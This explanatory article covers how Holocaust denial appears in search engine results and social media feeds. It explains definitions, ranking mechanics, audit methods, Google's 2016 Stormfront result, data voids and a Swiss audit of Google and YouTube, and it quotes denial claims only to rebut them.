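# Genocide denial in search results and recommended feeds

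## What denial is, how content is ranked, and how audits measure it

Genocide denial is the claim that a documented genocide did not happen, or that its central facts, such as its scale, methods or intent, are false. Much of it now circulates online, where search engines rank web pages and social media feeds select posts that users have not asked for. The order matters because people see the top items first and never see most of the rest. In 2016, when users asked Google whether the Holocaust happened, the first result was a page denying it. Platforms have also wrongly removed lessons about the Holocaust as hate speech.

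### Genocide, denial and distortion

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) defines the crime of genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Because genocide requires this intent, a person can accept that every death occurred and still deny the genocide by attributing the deaths to war, disease or a bad harvest.

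The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) has a more specific definition for the Holocaust. Its *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* describes denial as speech and propaganda that reject "the historical reality and the extent" of the murder of the Jews by Nazi Germany and those who helped it. The definition covers public doubt about the main methods of killing (gas chambers, mass shooting, starvation and torture) and about whether the Nazis intended the genocide. It also covers the accusation that Jews invented or exaggerated the Holocaust for money or political advantage. IHRA's member countries adopted the text by consensus in Toronto on 10 October 2013, but it has no legal force.

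Distortion misrepresents the Holocaust without denying it outright. IHRA lists five forms:

- excusing or minimising the Holocaust or its main elements, including the part played by Nazi Germany's collaborators and allies
- grossly understating the number of victims, against reliable sources
- blaming the Jews for their own genocide
- presenting the Holocaust as a good thing
- shifting responsibility for the Nazi camps onto other nations or ethnic groups

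IHRA separates denial from statements that celebrate the Holocaust, because celebrating the killing admits that it took place, but it calls such statements a radical form of antisemitism. *What is distortion*, a guide on a website devoted to the problem, adds forms of distortion that have become apparent since 2013, such as misusing the word "Holocaust" for other events.

The two categories overlap. A post that puts the number of Jewish victims at 300,000 rejects the extent of the killing, which makes it denial, but it also grossly minimises the number of victims, which IHRA classes as distortion. Researchers who label posts have to decide how to classify such cases. A study that counts distortion as well as denial will find more offending material than one that counts only denial, even on the same platform in the same week.

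Several independent kinds of evidence establish the Holocaust. Allied armies captured millions of German documents in 1945, and prosecutors at the Nuremberg trials submitted tens of thousands of them, according to *Combating Holocaust Denial* by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). They included the reports in which the Einsatzgruppen, mobile killing units, recorded their own shootings, and the minutes of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials agreed to cooperate in mass murder across the continent. German soldiers, police and official camera crews left photographs and film. Survivors testified, as did perpetrators, including the former commandant of Auschwitz. No single document counts all the dead, so historians reach the figure of six million from German records and from population data before and after the war. USHMM's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*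 lists about 2.7 million Jews killed at five killing centres, about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres, 800,000 to a million in ghettos and other camps, and at least 250,000 elsewhere. Physical traces survive even where the Germans tried to erase them. At Sobibór, in occupied Poland, archaeologists found mass graves and the remains of gas chambers. Investigators at first took ten men whose skeletons lay at the site for Polish partisans, but *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* (Diepenbroek, Amory and colleagues, 2021) linked their DNA to lineages common among Ashkenazi Jews.

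Deniers tend to attack one piece of evidence at a time, and an English libel case shows why that fails. The writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, and lost. In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, the judge (Gray, 2000) accepted that individual pieces of evidence about Auschwitz were open to question, since the need to fumigate clothing might explain some orders of poison and some witnesses exaggerated. But the documents, the testimony and the redesign of the buildings corroborated one another, and he concluded that "no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" that gas chambers there killed hundreds of thousands of Jews. Irving had relied on a report by Fred Leuchter, who assumed that killing people takes a higher concentration of cyanide than fumigation does, when it takes a concentration 22 times lower. Leuchter's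 claim fits in a sentence but takes a paragraph of chemistry to correct, which gives errors like it an advantage in a list of short search results.

Gray also cautioned that establishing what happened is a task for historians, not courts, and that merely questioning aspects of the Holocaust does not make a person a denier. Both cautions apply to anyone who labels web pages. Within those limits, the Holocaust works well as a test of ranking systems because an auditor can mark a result as accurate or false without first settling the history.

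### How a search engine orders pages

Google's guide for website owners divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. Serving consists of matching and ranking.

1. *Crawl.* No central register of web pages exists. Programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download the text, images and videos they find. Site owners can also submit lists of their pages. The crawlers skip some pages, for example those behind a login.
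2. *Index.* Software analyses each page's text, title and images and stores the result in a very large database, the index. It groups pages with similar content and chooses the most representative one to show, so a tract copied onto fifty sites may compete as a single page.
3. *Match.* When someone types a query, the engine searches the index for pages that fit it.
4. *Rank.* The engine orders the matching pages by estimated quality and relevance, from hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device.

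Google does not accept payment for a higher rank. Its guide does not give the weight of any factor, so outsiders can see the order of the results but not how Google calculates it.

Denial can get through at the matching step, because quality signals can only choose among the pages that matched the query. A search for "Holocaust" matches many pages from museums, encyclopaedias and universities, but a search for a denier's slogan matches pages that contain the slogan, and historians seldom use such slogans as titles. An audit's results therefore depend heavily on which queries the researchers typed, and finding no denial for one phrasing is weak evidence about another.

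### How a feed orders posts

A feed relies on predictions about the user because it has no search query to match. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, in a version updated in June 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and Pages (public profiles of organisations and public figures) that a user has chosen to follow. The system first gathers those posts, leaving out any that reviewers or software have flagged as breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict whether the user will scroll past each post, open a link and stay on the page, or look at the list of people who liked the post. The system uses these predictions to calculate a relevance score and put the posts in order. During this process, it also reduces the distribution of what Meta calls problematic content. The general term for this is demotion, which lowers a post's rank, or keeps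 it out of recommendations, without deleting it.

Posts from strangers come through a separate system. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* draws on a portion of the public content on Facebook and applies a second, stricter filter, the company's Recommendation Guidelines, so a post can be allowed on Facebook but ineligible for recommendation.

X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed along with an explanation of the arithmetic. The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A neural network then estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

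score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights that push a post down. Filters remove spam and gore, but none of the fifteen predictions is about whether a post is true.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such a formula. Suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20, and that the feed has two candidates for the next place, a museum's post about a deportation and a post that denies the gas chambers.

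| Action | Weight | Museum post: predicted rate | Museum post: points | Denial post: predicted rate | Denial post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Share | 20 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | **0.16** | | **0.52** |

Users are three times as likely to like the museum's post as the denial post, but the museum's post still scores far lower. Most of the denial post's points come from comments, and the formula ignores their tone. A furious correction raises the comment rate as much as praise does, so readers who know the history and rebut the post can spread it to more people.

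The ranking depends on the weights. If all three actions counted equally, the museum's post would rank first, with a score of 0.066 to the denial post's 0.060. A penalty for predicted reports could also put the museum's post first. If 0.4 per cent of viewers would report the denial post and none would report the museum's, any report weight below −90 would be enough.

Real weights have at times favoured replies far more than this. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, taken at face value, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University. With those weights and the same invented rates, the denial post would score 0.83 and the museum's 0.088. These scores leave out other actions, including predicted negative feedback, which also had a high weight in the 2023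 formula, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. A denial post would fall in the ranking if it led enough people to press "not interested" instead of arguing.

### Four ways to audit a ranking system

An algorithm audit feeds a system chosen inputs and records its outputs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) uses a somewhat broader definition that covers any empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour, including studies that read the code. Bandy found 62 such audits, of which 25 examined search engines and only 8 examined recommendation systems. This imbalance helps explain why the older evidence on Holocaust denial is stronger for search than for feeds.

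A system's code shows which user actions affect ranking and where the system filters out posts. X's released code, for instance, scores posts using both predicted replies and predicted reports. Code alone cannot show what anyone saw on a given day, because that also depends on the trained model, the available posts and each user's history. X's May 2026 release partly addresses this limitation by including a miniature pre-trained model that outsiders can run.

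Published code also becomes outdated. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platforms change their weights often, and Social Media Today reports that X never updated its 2023 release, despite promising to. X released new code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that partial publication will bring clarity, because the role of X's Grok AI model remains uncertain.

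**Direct scraping.** Researchers can also collect data with automated queries, often through an application programming interface (API), which companies provide so that programs can request data. The method is cheap and produces tidy data, so it suits counting, such as finding how many posts under a hashtag deny the Holocaust. But a scraped list is weak evidence of what a user would have seen. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, point out that APIs leave out clicks, scrolling, browser type and the user's location, and sometimes return different results from the ordinary web page.

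A virtual agent is a program that imitates a user. Bandy calls an audit that uses such programs a "sock puppet" audit. Ulloa and colleagues built their agents from browser extensions and ran hundreds of them on eight search engines, including Google, Bing, Russia's Yandex and China's Baidu. Each agent deleted its cookies and browsing history before every search, and all the agents started at the same minute. They scrolled and clicked through the results, with a target of 50 results each for text, news, images and video, and sent every page to a server. A new round began every seven minutes.

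The elaborate timing is meant to separate two causes of differing results. Personalisation adjusts results to a user's location or history. Randomisation produces differences even between users in identical conditions. Deleting the history and fixing the location control for personalisation. To measure randomisation, Ulloa and colleagues ran agents under the same conditions on several machines with different network addresses. When agents in Berlin and Kyiv receive different results for the same question, the difference points to location only if it is larger than the difference among the Berlin agents. A screenshot from one person's browser proves only that a result appeared once, so it cannot support such a comparison.

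An agent with no history represents a "default user" who may resemble few actual people. Layout changes on websites break the software, and some sites block it. Yandex allowed so few requests from one address that Ulloa and colleagues collected only the first page of its text and news results. Auditing feeds also raises an ethical problem, because an agent has to like or watch posts to train a feed, and those actions can affect what real users see. Researchers who train an agent to like denial may therefore be promoting it. Bandy lists audits with such side effects separately, as "carrier puppet" studies.

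**Crowdsourced or donated data.** To learn what real people saw, researchers can pay users to run searches, ask them to install a browser extension that logs the pages they visit, or collect records that volunteers donate. The results are realistic but hard to control, since each participant searches at a different time, from a different place and with a different history. The researchers also need a varied group of people who will agree to tracking, and committed deniers seem less likely than most to volunteer. If one post in 10,000 contains denial and a volunteer sees 200 posts a day, that volunteer will see one such post about every 50 days, so a short study with a few hundred participants would find few examples.

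### Prevalence, exposure, amplification and effect

Claims that an algorithm "spreads" denial can refer to four different quantities, including prevalence and exposure, which can differ widely. If a hypothetical platform holds 10,000 posts about Auschwitz and 100 of them are denial, the prevalence of denial is 1 per cent, whether or not anyone opens those posts. If a group of users viewed posts about Auschwitz 1,000 times last week and 50 of those views were of denial, their exposure was 50 views, or 5 per cent of what they saw on the subject.

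Amplification can only be measured against a baseline. If users saw denial 50 times in a ranked feed and would have seen it 20 times in a feed ordered by time, the ranking multiplied their exposure by 2.5. If the baseline is instead a random draw from all posts on the subject, with 10 expected views, the factor is 5. Both figures are correct for their baselines. Choosing a baseline can be difficult in practice. Facebook lets users switch to a feed in reverse order of time, but according to Meta that feed also leaves out recommended posts. If an audit compares a pair of virtual agents, one on each feed, a difference between them could come from the order of the posts or from the missing recommendations.

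Scraping can estimate prevalence, donated records can estimate exposure, and agents are the usual tool for measuring amplification. None of these methods measures the effect on belief. The 50 views may have persuaded ten people or nobody, and some viewers may have checked the claims on a museum's website. To measure that effect, researchers have to ask people what they believe, preferably after randomly assigning who sees the posts.

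## Google's answer to "Did the Holocaust happen?" in 2016

In December 2016, Google's first result for the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" was a page titled "Top 10 reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen". It came from Stormfront, an American neo-Nazi website founded by a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Twelve years earlier, Google had responded to a similar complaint by adding a notice without changing the ranking.

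### The 2004 precedent

In March 2004, a Google search for "Jew" ranked Jew Watch, an antisemitic site, ahead of about 1.72 million other pages. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in Northern California, asked Google why. David Krane, a spokesman, replied that Google ranked pages by the number and prominence of the pages linking to them. He said a link from the *Wall Street Journal* counted for more than one from an obscure hate site, but hundreds or thousands of small links added up. Google would not change the order by hand, he said, unless a page broke a local law. Seth Finkelstein, who investigated the ranking, concluded that "Google ranks popularity, not authority". *Joogle, Part 2* (dw, 2004) reports that he also found Jew Watch missing from Google's French and German versions.

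A petition to remove the site drew more than 118,000 replies, according to its organiser. Google kept the site in its listings and added a notice about offensive results. According to The Independent, the notice read, "Sometimes subtleties of language cause anomalies to appear that cannot be predicted."

Outsiders then changed the ranking. JTA's *Google flap shows Web challenge* recounts that the blogger Daniel Sieradski asked other sites to link to Wikipedia's article on the word "Jew", and within weeks that article ranked first. Jew Watch's hosting company also took the site offline for nearly a week, and several people told JTA that this had lowered its rank. Neo-Nazi sites responded with their own linking campaign, since the method works for anyone with enough willing websites.

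### Three weeks in December

Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist at the *Guardian*, reported the Stormfront result on Sunday 11 December 2016. It was still first the next day, when a Google spokesperson said that the company removed content only in very limited cases, such as illegal material, malware and breaches of its rules for website owners. Google had taken a similar position in 2004, when co-founder Sergey Brin was appalled by antisemitic results but thought it "a bad technology practice" to impose his own views on them, according to *A Top Google Result for the Holocaust Is Now a White Supremacist* (Roberts, 2016), which draws on Steven Levy's history of Google.

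According to Mic's *Google "Did the Holocaust happen" and a neo-Nazi website is the first*, Google ranked the Stormfront page directly above two reliable pages: Wikipedia's article on Holocaust denial and a list of common questions on the USHMM's website. A thread from a denial group's forum and a blog post called "The Holocaust hoax" appeared further down the first page.

The Forward's *How to Hurt Holocaust Denial Online?* describes how Cadwalladr paid Google £1.12 a click for an advertisement headed "The Holocaust really happened", which linked to Wikipedia. Google shows advertisements above the unpaid results, so hers appeared first and Stormfront second. An advertisement for the USHMM also appeared for the search. Neither advertisement is likely to have changed the order of the unpaid results, since nobody has produced serious evidence that advertising affects it.

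On 20 December Google announced that it had improved its algorithm to show more "high quality, credible content". It said it preferred automated fixes to removing bad results one by one. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines for twenty years, had been checking the query on several devices, logged out and in private browsing mode. In Search Engine Land's *Official*, he reported that the USHMM's page had moved to first place and Stormfront's to second. Two days later Stormfront often ranked above the museum again, second only to Sullivan's own article about the affair. By 24 December it had dropped to the middle of the second page. On 27 December it returned to the first page, below the museum, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged of denial*.

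Observers disagreed about whether Google had changed anything. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, saw no significant algorithm update after 15 December and attributed most of the movement to news stories about the controversy, which rank well for a week or so and then fade. He suspected a public relations exercise. Sullivan replied that the long-standing pages were moving too, which they had not done before, and that Google had no reason to invent a fix after saying that one would take time. He thought the change was real but weak. The evidence cannot settle the disagreement because it comes from one person's searches, made at irregular times and without the simultaneous repeats that Ulloa and colleagues used.

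Whatever Google changed, Holocaust denial still ranked highly for other wordings of the question. On 27 January 2017, The Forward's *On Holocaust Remembrance Day, Google Search Still Helps Deniers* reported that six of the top ten results for a search beginning "Is the Holo…" denied the Holocaust. Bing's results also depended on the wording. In December 2016, Bing ranked Wikipedia's article on denial first among ordinary web pages for "Did the Holocaust happen?", but its top result for "was the holocaust a hoax" was a page claiming the Holocaust was a hoax.

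### Why a denial page could rank first

Google never published the cause, so every explanation is an inference from the outside.

In *Is Google's eagerness to answer questions promoting more falsehood online?*, the sociologist Thomas Maher (2017) suggests that deniers' pages may have looked like the closest match to the query because museums and universities seldom ask whether the Holocaust happened, just as they seldom ask whether the Second World War did. He predicted that a museum page with the question as its title would go to the top. John Doherty, a specialist in search rankings, had already partly tested this idea by building a site called Did The Holocaust Happen. Sullivan saw it in seventh place on 20 December and once as high as second. But he also suspected that Doherty's colleagues were promoting the site with links, so the title may not fully explain its ranking.

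It is also easier for a page to reach the top of the results for a rare question. Cadwalladr found from Google's data that people searched "Did the Holocaust happen?" about 300 times a day, compared with 15,000 daily searches for "holocaust" and 5.5 billion on Google overall. A page needed enough links to outrank more than a million others for a common word like "Jew", but a small number of links might be enough for a question that few reliable pages address. Few people who would object to the result ever see it.

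Wording and rarity do not fully explain why the Stormfront page ranked first, because the Wikipedia and USHMM pages matched the question well enough to rank second and third. Some specialists suspected that clicks put it ahead. If most people who typed the question already leaned towards denial and chose the Stormfront page, a search engine that used clicks to rank pages would move it up. Google has consistently denied that clicks affect its rankings directly. Sullivan thought they might affect rankings indirectly through RankBrain, a machine-learning part of the ranking system, but said he was speculating. The *Guardian* then credited him with saying that Google had changed its algorithm to favour popular sites and make more money, and he protested that he had said neither.

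### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft named the wider problem, the "data void", in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines it as a search term for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper's harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. So few pages mention it that anyone who wrote a new one, with a little attention to search rankings, could probably get it onto the first page of results.

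Propagandists can exploit such gaps by writing pages around an unusual phrase and then encouraging people to search for it. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he typed "black on white crime" into Google and reached the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Few websites outside that movement used the phrase. After the murders, news coverage filled the gap, and white nationalists moved to a new phrase.

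In a later version of the report, Golebiewski and boyd list five types of data void. One is the "problematic query", a disturbing search that keeps returning bad results until someone publishes better material. "Did the Holocaust happen?" fits this type, but only in a narrow sense, because the web had plenty of reliable pages about the Holocaust but too few that answered that question. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages is not enough, because new bad pages take their place if nothing good does. Moving a page down can still matter a great deal. On Bing, fewer than 3 per cent of queries lead anyone to the second page of results, so Stormfront's drop to page two, while it lasted, probably removed most of its audience for the query.

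### Raters, authority and warning banners

Google made broader changes in 2017. Its quality raters judge samples of search results according to written instructions. In March, Google added an "Upsetting-Offensive" flag to those instructions for pages that, for example, promote hatred of an ethnic or religious group. It told raters to apply the flag even when a page gave searchers what they asked for, so a denial page could now receive a bad mark even for a denier's query.

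In April Google announced a new emphasis on "authoritative" sites, which gave them a better chance of ranking above pages that were popular but wrong, according to Fortune (2017). Finkelstein had drawn the same distinction in 2004. Raters cannot change a page's position themselves, but their reports help Google train the algorithms that order results for everyone. Unlike manual correction, this approach can improve results for queries that no journalist has noticed, but outsiders cannot trace any given result to a rater's judgement. Google has declined to explain how it identifies an authoritative site. It was too soon to say whether the changes would work, according to Fortune, though many of the worst examples had already gone. A Swiss audit tested the search engine again in 2022.

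Google also returned to explanatory notices, announcing a banner in 2022 that warned users when its systems had little confidence in the quality of the results. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues took 1.4 million queries from social media posts that urged people to search for something, and ran the full set three times between October 2023 and September 2024. The low-quality banner appeared for 0.021 per cent of the queries in the first round, 0.015 per cent in the second and none in the third, although the average quality of the websites in the results had barely changed. Using a model trained on the earlier banners, they identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked. The banner also never appeared when a query restricted the search to a single website, even Stormfront.

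### Whether searching corrects a false belief

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search for a doubtful claim before believing it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments with people in the United States. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, with and without encouragement to search online. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to provide the correct answers. In the fifth experiment, the search group had to use Google, and a browser extension recorded the results they saw.

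| Study | Comparison | Judgements of false articles | Rise in the share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As study 2, but three to six months after publication | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As study 2, with COVID-19 articles, within 72 hours | 772 | 6.7 points |
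| 5 | Separate groups, within 72 hours, with recorded results | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five studies. The effects are small by the usual statistical standard (Cohen's *d* between 0.12 and 0.21), but in the first study the rise of 5.7 percentage points meant 19 per cent more wrong judgements. In the second, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it switched to false. Studies 1 and 5 provide stronger evidence because their participants were randomly assigned to groups. In the other three, some participants might have changed their minds on a second reading even without a search.

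The recorded results suggest that data voids were the reason. When participants pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten, compared with 21 per cent of searches worded differently. For an article about an "engineered famine", 63 per cent of searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while no search for "famine" without that word did. Belief in the false articles rose among people who saw unreliable results, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that this difference does not prove causation, because people chose their own search terms.

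Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth study, so the advice does some good as well as harm. But the gain was consistent only for true stories from low-quality sources, not for those from mainstream outlets.

Later studies give more support to the claim that query wording matters than to a general warning against searching. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 queries from the fifth experiment, so their results are not an independent replication. Participants who recognised a false article had made more queries on average (1.82 against 1.53), borrowed fewer words from the headline and received results from better sources. Other studies have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people gave misleading videos lower credibility scores after an internet search than before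 it. According to *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Tu (2024) found that people who checked headlines online judged them more accurately than people who did not.

None of these experiments tested Holocaust denial. The effect could be smaller for Holocaust searches because most adults already know something about the Holocaust, whereas they seldom know anything about a two-day-old news story before they search. The risk seems greatest for a teenager who encounters a denier's slogan for the first time and types it into Google word for word.

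### The appeal of a less filtered search engine

Demoting denial may strengthen deniers' belief that powerful companies are hiding the truth, and some deniers compare search engines to prove it. *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025) describes such comparisons on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, but its figures come from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" message board. One 4chan user praised the Russian engine Yandex and told others to search for "Holocaust fake" on both Yandex and Google. Among 1,218 comments from 2018 to 2024 that compared at least three engines, 322 ranked Yandex best and 213 ranked it worst, while 139 ranked Google best and 298 ranked it worst. These counts are approximate because an AI model extracted the rankings, and its choice of the top engine matched those of two human readers only moderately well.

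The comments show that committed users treat Google's ranking as evidence of censorship, but not that demotion created or deepened the belief, because the study did not follow anyone's views over time. Much of the hostility had little to do with search results. DuckDuckGo, a smaller engine, came last even more often than Google, and many complaints about both were antisemitic claims about who owned them. Some users also objected to a fact-checker or the Anti-Defamation League appearing near the top of the results. They would find a museum's page in first place as suspicious as a missing Stormfront page, so Google could not satisfy them by leaving denial pages alone and adding better ones. Williams and Carley are more concerned about people who follow the advice to switch search engines. Yandex has promoted Russian state propaganda, and in 2024 an investment fund with close ties to the Kremlin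 bought it.

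## The Swiss audit of Google and YouTube

Five years after Google began to favour authoritative sites, researchers at the universities of Bern and Zurich ran 28 German queries about the Holocaust and COVID through Google Search and YouTube, and followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next. They included COVID to see whether the systems handle old falsehoods better than new ones. Very few results promoted falsehoods about the Holocaust, according to *Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2023). The Swiss Federal Office of Communication funded the work.

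### Agents, queries and chains

The team collected its data with 48 virtual agents running in Chrome and Firefox. To test personalisation, it gave 40 agents a political profile (left, centre-left, centre-right or right) and used the other eight as a control group. Before each search, an agent with a profile visited five websites that matched it: one news outlet, one party and the personal sites of three national politicians. The right-wing agents, for example, visited the websites of the weekly *Weltwoche* and the Swiss People's Party.

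The team used 14 queries for each subject. Half were neutral, such as "konzentrationslager" (concentration camp), and half expressed interest in a falsehood. For the Holocaust, the team took its list of falsehoods from an IHRA paper on distortion, then used Google Trends to find wordings that people often type. The agents searched six times, in the morning and evening on three dates about three weeks apart, and saved the top ten results each time. They collected 76,251 Google results and 76,100 YouTube results, but these included only 436 distinct web pages and 660 distinct videos because most agents received the same items.

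To test recommendations, each agent watched a starting video for 45 seconds, then watched YouTube's top recommendation for 45 seconds, and continued this way for 50 steps. The team used four starting videos. One was about the trial of the Holocaust denier Alfred Schaefer and dealt with falsehoods without rebutting them. Another was a *Spiegel TV* report on the "bizarre world" of deniers. The other two were a similar pair about COVID. The recommendation chains contained far more distinct videos than the searches did, so the team labelled only the 4,939 videos from the first 20 steps of three of the six waves.

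### What counted as promoting or debunking

Six trained students read each web page in full and watched the first three minutes of each video. They chose among four main labels, with a separate one for satire:

- *Promotes*: the item presents a falsehood as true.
- *Mentions*: it describes a falsehood without taking a position, or gives both sides equal weight.
- *Debunks*: it signals that the claim is false or at least doubtful.
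- *No falsehood mentioned*: it does not raise any false claim, or has nothing to do with the subject.

The list of Holocaust falsehoods covered distortion as well as denial. It included claims that Jews profit from the Holocaust, that most Germans knew nothing about it, and that the Allied bombing of Dresden was comparable or worse.

An item needed very little to count as debunking. German Wikipedia's article on Hitler's political testament barely qualified, because it described the "world Jewry" that Hitler blamed for the war as "alleged" and "fictitious". The label for items without falsehoods was also broad. For the query "nie wieder" ("never again"), YouTube returned German pop songs with that title, and the coders gave them the same label as a survivor's testimony or a history lesson that didn't mention denial.

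The students' labels matched the researchers' in more than 80 per cent of test cases. That is respectable for a task with so many judgements, but it leaves room for error in any category that contains only a few pages.

### Search results on the Holocaust and COVID

| System | Subject | Promoted | Mentioned | Debunked | No falsehood mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Holocaust | under 1% | 6% | 34% | over half |
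| Google Search | COVID | about 5% | 11% | 29% | over half |
| YouTube search | Holocaust | about 2% with mentions and satire | see left | 21% | 77% |
| YouTube search | COVID | about 4% with satire | 14% | 22% | 60% |
| YouTube recommendations | Holocaust | almost none | almost none | under 1% | about 99% |
| YouTube recommendations | COVID | almost none | almost none | almost none | about 99% |

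Google's results for Holocaust queries came mainly from educational institutions (37 per cent), such as the Anne Frank House and the USHMM, and from news media (30 per cent). The mix of sources was similar whether or not the query sought a falsehood. These results are much better than in December 2016, when a neo-Nazi page ranked first, but the comparison is not direct because the Swiss team did not search for "Did the Holocaust happen?" in any language. Holocaust denial is a crime in Switzerland and Germany, and Google removes results that break local law, so searchers elsewhere may see different results.

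The averages hide large differences between the seven queries that sought a falsehood.

| Query | Meaning | Google Search | YouTube search |
|---|---|---|---|
| holocaust-lüge | Holocaust lie | 80–100% debunked | up to 60% debunked |
| gaskammer-lüge | gas chamber lie | 80–100% debunked | up to 60% debunked |
| hitler hatte recht | Hitler was right | mostly no falsehood; up to 10% promoted | mostly no falsehood |
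| holocaustopfer übertrieben | Holocaust victims exaggerated | mostly no falsehood; up to 10% promoted | mostly no falsehood; some promoted |
| juden profitieren holocaust | Jews profit from the Holocaust | mostly no falsehood | mostly no falsehood |
| holocaust deutsche nicht wissen | Germans did not know | split between debunking and no falsehood | mostly no falsehood |
| bomben-holocaust | Holocaust by bombing | split between debunking and no falsehood | mostly no falsehood; some promoted |

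Google returned almost all rebuttals for the two queries ending in "lüge". German usage may have helped, because "Auschwitzlüge", literally "Auschwitz lie", is a common name for Holocaust denial itself. Journalists and historians therefore write pages that match such a query, which prevents the kind of data void that Stormfront filled in 2016. Fewer reliable pages are likely to contain the phrase "Hitler was right". People who searched for that, or for exaggerated victim numbers, mostly got accurate pages that did not address the claim behind the query.

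In a list of ten results, one page is 10 per cent. If every agent saw the same page promoting denial once in every wave, that page would account for 288 of the roughly 38,000 Holocaust results on Google, or about 0.8 per cent. The figure of "under 1 per cent" could therefore depend on how a student labelled one or two pages.

Google did worse on COVID. Up to four in ten results for "corona-diktatur" (corona dictatorship) and "corona-lüge" (corona lie) promoted falsehoods, perhaps because both were slogans in Swiss politics at the time. Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that search engines handle recent falsehoods less well than established ones. The comparison is slightly skewed against the COVID results, because the codebook classed the claim that the virus was made in a laboratory as false when its origin was still in dispute. But neither slogan depends on the virus's origin, so the conclusion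 probably holds.

### Reading the regression

Makhortykh and colleagues also ran a regression on each set of search results to estimate how the odds of one label against another change with the type of query, the browser, the profile or the wave when the other factors stay the same. The numbers in their table make sense only as odds ratios, for which 1 means no effect, although the team calls them log-odds, for which 0 means no effect. The values for browser and profile all lie between 0.98 and 1.02, and the team reports that neither factor had a significant effect.

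The main result for Google is that, when queries sought a falsehood, the odds of a result promoting one rather than debunking one were about one-eleventh as high for the Holocaust as for COVID (odds ratio 0.09). According to the model, the COVID queries in the first wave returned about 13 promoting results for every 100 debunking ones, and the Holocaust queries returned about one. The gap was much narrower on YouTube search, with an odds ratio of 0.55.

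Such a ratio can rise because promotion increases or because debunking decreases. On YouTube, the odds of promotion relative to debunking were 6.35 times as high for neutral COVID queries as for those that sought a falsehood, mainly because the neutral queries returned so few debunking videos. Only one query in each group returned any promoting videos, and they made up about a tenth of that query's results in both cases.

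The odds of promotion rather than debunking also changed over time. From early June, Google's odds were about 1.5 to 1.7 times those of the first wave, while YouTube search's fell to 0.62 times their starting level by late June. A team that audited both on a single day could have reached a different view of which was improving. All these estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the model treats more than 75,000 Google results as separate observations when they are copies of a few hundred pages.

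### Few denial videos, and few rebuttals

About 99 per cent of the recommended videos that the team labelled did not mention any falsehood about the Holocaust or COVID. Fewer than 1 per cent of the steps led to a video promoting denial, so fewer than one 20-step chain in five would have included such a video. The starting video made little difference to this rate. Agents that began with the Schaefer video received more recommendations from hyperpartisan and conspiracy channels than those that began with the *Spiegel TV* report, but that content rarely included false claims and had almost disappeared by the last wave the team labelled.

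Most of the videos YouTube recommended to the agents were about other subjects. Just over half of the recommendations came from news channels. More than a quarter came from a mixed group that included project management advice, IT consultancy and a channel of Bud Spencer and Terence Hill films. About a sixth came from educational channels, many of them run by German universities.

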